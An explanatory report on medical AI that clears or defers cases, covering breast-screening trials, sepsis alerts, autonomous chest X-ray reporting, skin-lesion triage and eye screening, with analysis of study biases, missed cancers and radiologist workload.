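The examinations tagged as normal matter most for case routing because no radiologist would read them. The software scored every examination in both groups, so outcomes for those it rated normal can be compared between the groups. The rates below are unadjusted and calculated from the study's counts.

| Examinations the AI rated normal | AI group | Per 1,000 | Control group | Per 1,000 |
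|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | | 107,164 | |
| Sent to consensus conference | 8,032 | 51.9 | 5,454 | 50.9 |
| Recalled | 1,905 | 12.3 | 1,162 | 10.8 |
| Biopsy | 82 | 0.53 | 86 | 0.80 |
| Cancer | 20 | 0.13 | 25 | 0.23 |

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the tag may be useful because it makes radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, but the raw counts do not show this. Radiologists in the AI group sent tagged examinations to conference about as often as the control group did, and recalled slightly more of the women. Yet they found 20 cancers, when at the control group's rate they would have found about 36.

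The gap may have arisen because the tag made radiologists less attentive to subtle signs of cancer. The two groups may also have contained different examinations. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged examination could have submitted the report through other software, which would have moved a likely cancer out of the AI group. With only 45 cancers in total, chance could account for much of the gap too.

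### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

Radiologists chose whether to report each examination in Vara's software or in their usual program, so assignment to the groups was not random. The researchers learned from feedback sessions during the study that the AI's output was influencing this choice. Some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in Vara's software, which could present them one after another, and then read the rest in their usual program.

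They had practical reasons. Vara's software at first lacked a function for enlarging all four images together, which helps with suspicious cases. Marks that radiologists made in one program also did not display properly in another, which was awkward at consensus conferences. As a result, the control group had more of the examinations that the AI had not tagged, and therefore more cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias".

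The original analysis plan no longer worked, so the researchers simulated several alternatives and chose overlap weighting, the only one that removed the bias and still had enough statistical power. For each pair of readers, they estimated the probability that an examination would land in the AI group, separately for tagged and untagged examinations. They then weighted each examination by its probability of landing in the other group. For example, if a pair of radiologists used Vara's software for 90 of 100 tagged examinations, those 90 get a weight of 0.1 each and the other 10 get 0.9 each, so both groups add up to 9. Radiologists who always or never used the AI hardly count, so the result mostly describes those who used it for some examinations but not others.

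The weighting makes a large difference. Without it, the AI group's detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0, a gain of about 8%, and its recall rate was higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The finding that AI did not raise recalls therefore depends entirely on the weighting. Two checks support the method. Adding age, breast density and screening round left the detection result unchanged, and a placebo comparison with no real intervention gave a difference of only 0.8%, although its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. No such method can correct for what a radiologist noticed in the image before choosing a program, because no one recorded it.

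The switching also meant that some of the supposedly unaided readings in the control group were of cases the AI had deferred. A radiologist who had just cleared the tagged examinations and moved to the other program knew that the AI had not tagged the remaining ones as normal. If that knowledge made radiologists more careful, or quicker to recall patients, the control group does not show how they would have decided without AI.

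#### What if no one had read the tagged examinations?

PRAIM's estimate for case routing comes from recalculating the same data. The researchers counted every tagged examination as normal and removed anything the radiologists had found in it. Routing cases this way would have cut readings by 56.7%. Detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15.0% lower.

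The detection figure mostly reflects a gain that was already there when radiologists read every examination. That gain was 17.6%, and leaving the tagged examinations unread reduced it slightly. The fall in recalls, however, does come from the unread examinations. Across both groups, radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose examinations the AI rated normal and found 45 cancers among them. In a programme that screened a million women a year with the same results, leaving those examinations unread would spare about 6,500 women a needless recall and leave about 100 cancers unfound until the next screening or the first symptoms.

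The recalculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining 43% of examinations the same way they did in PRAIM. A later section covers how a changed caseload affects attention.

### Leaving two-thirds unread in Córdoba

The Spanish trial, AITIC, came closer to testing case routing itself. Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran it in the Córdoba screening programme from March 2022 to January 2024, with 31,301 women aged 50 to 71. About 55% of the women had ordinary digital mammograms, and the rest had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial in detail.

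Each examination went through two processes in parallel. In the standard one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, a commercial system called Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 were recorded as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with the AI's support.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
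| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, a statistically significant gain, but it also recalled 14.8% more women. Before the trial, the researchers had decided that the AI strategy would count as "noninferior", or not meaningfully worse, on either measure if it was no more than 5% worse. It met that limit for detection but not for recall. The share of recalls that turned out to be cancer hardly changed. Based on the published percentages, the AI strategy recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, or about six extra false alarms per extra cancer.

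The net gain of 30 cancers came from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support. Both strategies found 174 of the cancers, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, Transpara had scored 11 as low risk, so no radiologist in the AI strategy would have looked at them. Two radiologists read the other 13 with AI support and missed them. Reading the high-scoring examinations with AI therefore found a net 41 more cancers than standard reading, while leaving the low-scoring ones unread missed 11. A programme that used Transpara to support radiologists on every examination might have found up to 239 cancers, but without the savings in labour.

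The 11 missed cancers amount to about one for every 1,800 unread examinations. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a post by Transpara's manufacturer, compares them with the 54 that standard reading missed. The like-for-like comparison is 24 cancers missed by the AI strategy against 54 by standard reading, which still favours the AI strategy. The post also reports that only one of the two standard readers had seen the cancer in 91% of the cases the AI strategy missed. That percentage fits 10 of the 11, and suggests these were subtle cancers that a single radiologist might well have missed too.

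The results also differed between the two kinds of imaging. On ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. On tomosynthesis, detection and recall hardly changed and readings fell by 65.5%, but 9 of the 11 cancers in the unread group were in tomosynthesis examinations. A clinic that uses only tomosynthesis could expect far fewer readings, but no clear gain in detection to offset the cancers in examinations that no radiologist reads.

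#### The limits of comparing each woman with herself

Both strategies assessed the same women, so differences between patient groups could not distort the comparison, unlike in PRAIM. But the trial cannot show what happens when the AI clears a woman who has cancer. The 11 women with low scores were diagnosed because two other radiologists had read their images. With the AI strategy alone, they would have gone home, and their cancers would have been found months or years later.

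Researchers usually measure such harm by counting "interval cancers", which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. A paired trial cannot compare the two strategies on this measure, because if either strategy finds a cancer, the woman is treated, and the cancer can no longer appear as an interval cancer for the strategy that missed it. Cancers that both strategies missed may still appear later, but they count equally against both.

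In AITIC, radiologists read the deferred examinations as part of an AI workflow, so the calculation did not have to rely on decisions made without AI, as the earlier simulations did. But the radiologists also had the AI's support while reading, so the effect of receiving a deferred case cannot be separated from the effect of seeing the AI's advice about it.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for further studies of the legal and safety questions raised by examinations that no radiologist reads. Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, states that the system's European certificate covers its use as an aid to radiologists but not autonomous use.

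### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, so researchers could compare interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. At least one radiologist read every examination. The AI sorted examinations into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and it helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

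There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists a reduction in interval cancers among its main points, but also quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not powered to show superiority. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, including 75 invasive cancers, compared with 89 in the group without AI, but the researchers present these counts as descriptive only.

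Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* show where the higher sensitivity came from:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

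Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, the two numbers would be about equal. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by all cancers found in the period, so any extra cancer found at screening raises it. Finding a cancer one round earlier can be valuable, but higher sensitivity alone does not show how many women benefited.

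ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that an earlier analysis of MASAI found a 44% reduction in radiologists' readings. AITIC achieved a larger reduction, 63.6%, because no radiologist read the clearest examinations. MASAI is the strongest evidence for using AI to reduce the number of radiologists reading low-risk examinations from two to one. It cannot show whether removing the remaining radiologist would be safe, since that radiologist may have caught some of the cancers that the AI rated as low risk. A trial could settle this by randomising women as MASAI did, leaving the clearest examinations unread by radiologists as AITIC did, and counting interval cancers over the following two years.

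The largest trial now under way will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that nearly 700,000 women are set to take part over three years, at 30 sites across the UK, and that a specialist will still see every scan.

### A certificate for unread mammograms

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its software had received CE certification for what it calls "autonomous triage". A medical device of this class needs CE certification before a company can sell it in the European Union. The software may report examinations that it classifies as clearly normal, with no radiologist reading them. Vara says no other breast-screening AI in the world has such a certificate. The certificate covers only organised population screening, not diagnostic uses such as examining a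 woman who sees a doctor about a lump.

At least one radiologist must read each remaining examination. This could allow a larger change than PRAIM's recalculation described, because PRAIM and AITIC both kept two readers for examinations that the AI did not clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software* reports that Vara had already obtained approval in October 2025 for its software as an independent second reader. If a programme used AI both to clear examinations and as the second reader for the rest, radiologists would read less than half of the examinations, and only once each. Neither PRAIM nor AITIC tested that combination.

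Vara describes PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* fairly objects that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, a different use from the certified one. PRAIM still offers some relevant evidence, because radiologists read more than 260,000 examinations that the software rated normal and found only 45 cancers. But the radiologists may have missed some cancers, and the follow-up that would reveal them is not yet available. The Next Web also notes that Vara has not named the body that assessed the software. That body may have seen evidence that Vara has not published.

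The certificate also requires more than an accurate model. Vara says it received the certificate largely because of a monitoring system, described in a later section, that can return a site to full human reading.

Certification allows Vara to sell this use of the software, but national guidelines determine whether a screening programme can adopt it. Germany's programme follows a binding guideline, and two readers examine each mammogram. DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte* ("What is better than two doctors") quotes a German guideline according to which AI has the potential to replace some of the work of double reading, with results at least as good. This statement supports further change but does not permit programmes to leave mammograms unread.

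Neither Vara's announcements nor The Next Web's report mentions a specific programme that has started using autonomous triage. On the day of the certification, Vara wrote that screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". If guidelines change to allow it, adoption could be quick, at least in Germany, where Vara says more than half of the national screening programme already runs on its software.

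## Deferral in sepsis alerts, chest X-rays, skin clinics and eye screening

In breast screening, a deferred examination goes to a radiologist who would have read it anyway. Elsewhere in medicine, a deferral can put the patient in a queue, send them to another hospital or, with one sepsis system, trigger no action.

### The sepsis patient without a score

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so some hospitals run software that checks patients' records for warning signs. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe one such system, COMPOSER, in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. Every hour, COMPOSER uses 40 items, such as heart rate, temperature and white blood cell count, to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it.

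Missing data are a particular danger because COMPOSER fills gaps with older or average values when a patient has had no recent blood tests. A sick patient could then get a low score, which could falsely reassure staff.

COMPOSER therefore checks whether its training data include patients similar to the new one. A neural network condenses the new patient's record into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to old measurements. COMPOSER compares this list with two reference sets, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it. For each set, it calculates the share of reference patients who are at least as unusual as the new patient. It calculates a risk score only if that share is above 5% in at least one set. Otherwise, it labels the patient "indeterminate".

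This form of conformal prediction screens out only unfamiliar patients, so a borderline case still gets a score if enough of the reference patients had similar records. The developers chose the reference sets in a way that favoured catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms, so most deferrals are for patients without sepsis.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on past data from two American health systems. In intensive care, it withheld a score for 25% to 28% of the hours without sepsis and 12% to 14% of the hours with it. In emergency departments, the figures were 14% to 16% and 7% to 10%. These are shares of hours, and a patient who is indeterminate one hour may get a score the next, once blood results arrive. In a typical test group, about 1% of patients with sepsis had no score in any of the relevant hours.

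In one hospital's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. Deferral may not explain the whole difference, because COMPOSER also treats old measurements differently. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the share of alarms that were correct, which was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. Such a large fall in false alarms should have raised that share much more.

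A model tends to defer more often in hospitals that did not supply its training data. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, built a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will die in hospital and flags uncertain predictions for a clinician. It flagged 29.4% of patients at the hospital where they trained it and 38.6% in a database from many other hospitals. The extra deferrals did not fully make up for the unfamiliar patients, since the selective risk on the predictions it did not flag still rose from about 15% to 19%.

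#### Two emergency departments in San Diego

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, which went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's score crosses a threshold, an alert appears the next time a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. The alert then stays silent for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the answer. Each nurse saw an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses closed 5.9% of all alerts without answering.

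An indeterminate patient has no score, so the software sends no alert and staff aren't required to act. Boussina and colleagues describe no separate notice for these patients, so a nurse who opens the chart sees the same thing as for a patient with a low score. The software tries again an hour later, and until then the patient depends on staff noticing the signs of sepsis themselves.

That would also happen without AI, if staff stayed equally watchful. But a nurse who expects an alert for sepsis might be reassured when none appears. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how users should treat indeterminate patients differently from those with low scores. They suggest sorting deferrals by cause, so that a deferral due to missing data could prompt staff to order blood tests.

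The before-and-after study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 1,152 of whom arrived in the five months after COMPOSER went live. Of these 1,152 patients, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference corresponds to 22 more survivors than predicted.

Mortality in the earlier period was 10.3%, so less than half of the estimated 1.9-point reduction is an observed fall. The rest depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the five months ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes are worse in winter, but the result then depends on how well the statistical model adjusted for season. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

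Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study cannot show whether abstaining contributed. It compares the same departments before and after they received the alerts, staff training and months of preparation. No group of patients was scored by a version of the software that never abstained. The study also does not report how often the live system labelled patients indeterminate, or what happened to those patients.

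The study also included only patients with sepsis, but COMPOSER abstains mainly to prevent false alarms in patients without it. Boussina and colleagues note that they did not assess harms to other patients, such as unnecessary antibiotics. A trial could isolate the effect of abstaining by randomly assigning patients to the existing software or to a version that gives everyone a score, and following all of them, whether or not they turn out to have sepsis.

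### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the company Oxipit, received European certification in March 2022. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes the certificate as the first for a fully autonomous AI product in medical imaging. If the software classes a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, it issues the report without a radiologist. According to Sectra's product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, all other X-rays go to the radiologist's worklist in order of priority, with suspected findings marked on the image.

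When ChestLink defers an X-ray, the patient therefore waits for a radiologist, as every patient did before. The wait can be long. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had been waiting more than 30 days for a report. But if no one reads the X-ray, the doctor who requested it can at least see that the report is missing.

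AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports on a Danish test of ChestLink with 1,529 X-rays from four hospitals. The software cleared 120 of the 429 that radiologists considered normal, or 28%. That was only 7.8% of all the X-rays, because most were abnormal. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, said none of its errors was major.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) review 11 studies of this kind of software, including the Danish one, in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The table is calculated from their counts for four of these studies. They had to reconstruct the counts for all but the Danish study from published accuracy figures.

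| Patients | X-rays | Cleared by the AI | Share of abnormal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 77 |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 50 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| Multiple sites, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

The last two columns can give opposite impressions of the same system. In India, the software cleared a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one in 1,000 cleared X-rays was abnormal because abnormal X-rays made up only 0.3% of the total. In Denmark, one in 13 cleared X-rays was abnormal, although the software caught 99% of the abnormal ones. A hospital choosing such a system needs both figures for patients like its own.

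Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use, but their review has weaknesses. It reports that the systems cleared 15.0% to 99.8% of X-rays, although the 28% it lists for Denmark is the share of normal X-rays cleared, not the share of all X-rays.

Only one large study took place in live practice, a Russian one that Vasilev also led. The software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays, including 290 that were abnormal. But the review's counts for this study include no false alarms and list 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, although the reviewers put the usual range at 1% to 20%. Every X-ray that the software did not clear seems to have been counted as abnormal, which would make the reported specificity of 100% largely meaningless.

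A larger test of ChestLink used a year of past X-rays from Birmingham, England. Dr. Aditya Kale, the radiologist who led the test, says in an interview on the website of Oxipit, the manufacturer, that about 140,000 of nearly 200,000 X-rays were within the software's scope. It would have cleared just under 15,000, or 10.5% of those in scope and about 7% of the year's total. Kale says that 1% of abnormal cases were counted as missed once a consultant had reviewed the disagreements. He recommends running the software silently alongside radiologists before letting it issue reports.

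British hospitals cannot use ChestLink this way despite its certificate. Nash and colleagues explain that UK rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, has installed it for routine check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that healthy patients there can go home soon after the X-ray. Routine check-ups are probably the best use for ChestLink, since most people who attend them are well and few have symptoms that need explaining.

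A correct "normal" report can still mislead when the patient has symptoms. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. Unlike a radiologist who reads the request, software that assesses only the image cannot recommend one. In the workflow they propose, the requesting doctor could ask a radiologist to review any X-ray the AI had cleared, but this depends on the doctor doubting a reassuring report.

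### Skin lesions and the urgent cancer pathway

Dermatology services in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care, according to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of a lesion and suggests a diagnosis. A hospital can set DERM up so that patients whose lesions it rates benign leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the images.

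In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. A healthcare professional must review the results for people with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence comes from people with white skin. For everyone else, NICE lists such a review among the extra precautions to use "when necessary". In effect, NICE has added a deferral rule based on who was underrepresented in the evidence rather than on the model's confidence in a particular image. Daly, the head of Skin Analytics, writes in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that DERM is the only AI the NHS can deploy autonomously using its core funding.

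One hospital trust in north-west England chose to have a dermatologist check every discharge that DERM proposed. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, report on the first 1,230 lesions, which the trust assessed from November 2024. The published totals imply the following routes:

| DERM's output | Lesions | Next step | Seen in person |
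|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion needs a clinic visit | 711 | Dermatologist in person | 711 |
| Lesion is benign | 311 | Dermatologist checks the images | 80 |
| None, image unsuitable | 208 | Dermatologist checks the images | 165 |

The bottom row shows what happened after DERM deferred the 17% of lesions it could not analyse. A dermatologist reviewed the same images remotely, discharged 43 of the lesions and sent the other 165 (79%) to a clinic. A photograph that is too poor for the software is often too poor for a person as well, so the remote check mostly added a step before the appointment. The trust had already excluded many difficult lesions from DERM analysis, including those that were ulcerated, on the palms or soles, or hidden by hair or tattoos.

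In the middle row, the check found four cancers among 311 lesions that DERM had rated benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to remove the human check. The 80 clinic visits resulting from the check used about a quarter of the appointments that DERM would otherwise have saved. Only 35 of the 311 lesions had a biopsy, so DERM and the dermatologist may both have missed cancers among the rest.

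Among the lesions that went to biopsy with a diagnosis from DERM, the software had a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists. The comparison is a little unfair to the dermatologists because it counts only the first diagnosis on the biopsy request, even though they were suspicious enough of every lesion to request a biopsy. It also leaves out the images DERM could not analyse.

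Earlier results were more reassuring. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023) reported that no patient discharged by DERM had come back with cancer in the same lesion. This is weak evidence of safety, because patients with slow-growing cancers may not return for years, and some patients may go to a different hospital. Four patients in Birmingham did return with a lesion that proved to be cancer. On their first visits, DERM had either passed the lesion to a dermatologist for remote review or not assessed it at all, so people had made the first decisions. Four cases are too few to say whether deferral played any part, but they show that a system's own record can leave out errors on deferred patients.

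The trust's figures are not enough to answer NICE's question about skin colour, because only 16 of the 1,230 lesions came from Asian patients and 4 from African patients. NICE updated its plan for gathering evidence in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

### Eye photographs that the software rejects

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye photographs. Software can check these photographs for damage, but only if they are clear enough. Small pupils, cataracts and poor lighting can make an image "ungradable".

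*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied Google's software in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to a specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks. The software was meant to give a result within minutes, but in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). Most of the clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small. Nurses complained that the software rejected some slightly blurred images that they could read themselves.

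Under the original rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist at another site on another day. For some, this meant a long journey and a day's lost wages, even though there was no sign that anything was wrong with their eyes. Some nurses expected unnecessary referrals, so they discouraged patients from taking part. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would first review the rejected image and the patient's records, and refer the patient only if necessary.

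Deferral changed what the clinician did in this case. Without AI, a specialist would have looked at the blurred photograph and perhaps cleared the patient, but with AI it led straight to a referral. A simulation that reused the specialists' earlier readings would not have counted the extra journeys.

In 2018, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) became the first system on the American market to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In its main trial (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it gave no result for 33 of 852 people, or about 4%. In the main trial of a competitor, EyeArt, about one eye in eight was ungradable at first, but this fell to about 3% when staff used drops to widen the pupils of patients who needed them. The drops take time and blur the patient's vision for several hours, so a busy clinic may prefer to skip them and refer more people. A clinic can therefore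 expect its ungradable rate to depend on its rooms, cameras and staff as well as on the software.

### When no result looks like a good result

The four settings differ in how quickly a deferred patient can come to harm and in whether anyone would notice that the patient is still waiting.

| Setting | Time before delay may do harm | Who receives a deferred case | What is visible if no one acts |
|---|---|---|---|
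| Sepsis, COMPOSER | Hours | No one new | No alert, as with a low score |
| Chest X-ray, ChestLink | Hours to weeks, depending on the illness | Radiologist | A missing report |
| Skin lesion, DERM | Weeks | Dermatologist, first by photograph | An open urgent referral |
| Eye photograph, Thailand | Months | Eye specialist, often at another site | A missing result or a missed appointment |

Of the four settings, sepsis gives staff the least time to act, and its deferrals are the hardest to see. A label on the chart could give the reason for the deferral, such as missing blood results, which would tell staff what to do. This would be less intrusive than a pop-up notice for every indeterminate patient. At the rates in Shashikumar and colleagues' tests, a 20-bed intensive care unit would have about five such patients at any hour, and nurses would soon learn to dismiss the notices.

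With chest X-rays and skin lesions, false reassurance is more likely when the AI gives an answer than when it defers. A deferred patient still has a missing report or an open referral, which should eventually prompt someone to act. After a wrong "normal" report or a mistaken discharge, nothing is left outstanding, and the patient may ignore later symptoms because the test was clear.

Deferral also helps more when the person who receives the case can get information the model lacked. An eye specialist can widen the pupil and examine the retina directly, and a dermatologist in a clinic can feel the lesion or take a biopsy. A dermatologist who receives only the photograph DERM rejected can add much less. An emergency nurse could ask for a missing blood test, but only if the software shows that it is missing.

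None of the studies of COMPOSER, ChestLink or DERM compared clinicians' decisions on deferred patients with the decisions they would have made without AI. The English hospital trust came closest, since a dermatologist reviewed all 208 lesions that DERM could not analyse. But no one knows how many of the 165 patients sent to a clinic would still have gone there if the dermatologist had not known that DERM had rejected their photographs.

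## What the remaining cases do to workload, attention and skill

Case routing mostly removes the cases that clinicians deal with fastest, so the share of time saved is smaller than the share of cases removed. Disease is more common among the remaining cases, which arrive at a rate that depends on the software's thresholds.

### Reading time falls less than the number of readings

In PRAIM, the German screening study, Eisemann and colleagues timed the radiologists who used the AI. The table applies their mean times to 100 examinations from the AI group.

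| | Examinations | Mean reading time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 59.4 | 39 seconds | 39 minutes |
| Not tagged normal | 40.6 | 67 seconds | 45 minutes |
| All | 100 | 50 seconds | 84 minutes |

Leaving the tagged examinations unread would remove 59% of the readings but only about 46% of the reading time. However, radiologists could see the tag while they read, and it may have made them faster. The researchers could not time the control group, so no one knows how long the same examinations take without a tag. If they would take 67 seconds like the rest, switching directly from ordinary reading to case routing would save the full 59% of reading time. But in that case, the tag alone would save part of that time, with a radiologist still looking at every image.

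Other parts of the job shrink much less. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if the tagged examinations had gone unread, the number of consensus conferences, each of which requires at least three radiologists, fell by only 19.4%.

The large percentage savings also amount to few hours per reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes 22 NHS readers who read an average of 6,000 examinations a year. At PRAIM's reading speeds, 6,000 examinations take 84 hours, and leaving the tagged ones unread would save each reader 39 hours a year, or about one working week.

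Extra recalls take up some of the time saved. In the Spanish trial, AITIC, the AI strategy avoided 39,834 readings but recalled about 220 more women. If each avoided reading would have taken 39 seconds and each recall takes a radiologist 30 minutes, the extra recalls use up about a quarter of the 430 hours saved.

AI can also increase workload. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an additional AI reading raised workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The same study also simulated triage, with AI replacing the second reader for some examinations, and this cut workload by 37% to 44%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader entirely with Google's system. This removed half of the initial readings but cut reading time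 by only 32%, probably in part because someone has to settle disagreements. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that a project involving Google needed more of these arbitrations with AI, although total workload still fell.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, lists reductions in readings of 38% to 63% across programmes and simulations. The reviewers chose not to average these figures. They call the saving "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology" because whoever runs the system chooses the threshold.

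### More cancer in the queue

Standard reading in AITIC found 6.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The AI strategy found 228 cancers in the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read, or 20 per 1,000. Some of that increase comes from better detection, but cancer was also more common in the examinations that the AI passed on. Counting every cancer that either strategy found, the rate was 21 per 1,000 in those examinations and 8 per 1,000 in the whole group. Radiologists found one cancer in every 100 readings with the AI strategy, compared with one in every 316 with standard reading.

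People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did. One explanation, given in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner. They may also want stronger evidence before they report something unusual. Case routing should have the opposite effect, leading radiologists to catch more cancers and raise more false alarms.

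Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on working radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary caseload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed an average of 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance.

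The laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study and that no patient would be recalled, which may have made them quicker to flag a case. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but could not avoid it, because radiologists would notice if half their ordinary caseload had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer in 1% of cases would need thousands of normal mammograms.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish experiment, found a larger change. It used 758 past mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists who first read them in ordinary screening caught 61% of the cancers, with a specificity of 98%. The study's radiologists, who read without AI and were not told the proportion of cancers, caught 81%, but their specificity was only 67%. However, they were not the same people as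 the original readers, and they did not have the women's earlier images, which can help a radiologist dismiss a harmless finding.

Evans and colleagues also cite a laboratory study that seems to point the other way. Gur and colleagues found that changing the prevalence did not change how well readers ranked patients, as measured by AUROC. Both results can be true, because a radiologist who flags cases more readily will catch more cancers and raise more false alarms without getting any better at telling which patients have cancer. When Gur's team reanalysed their data, they found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as this explanation predicts.

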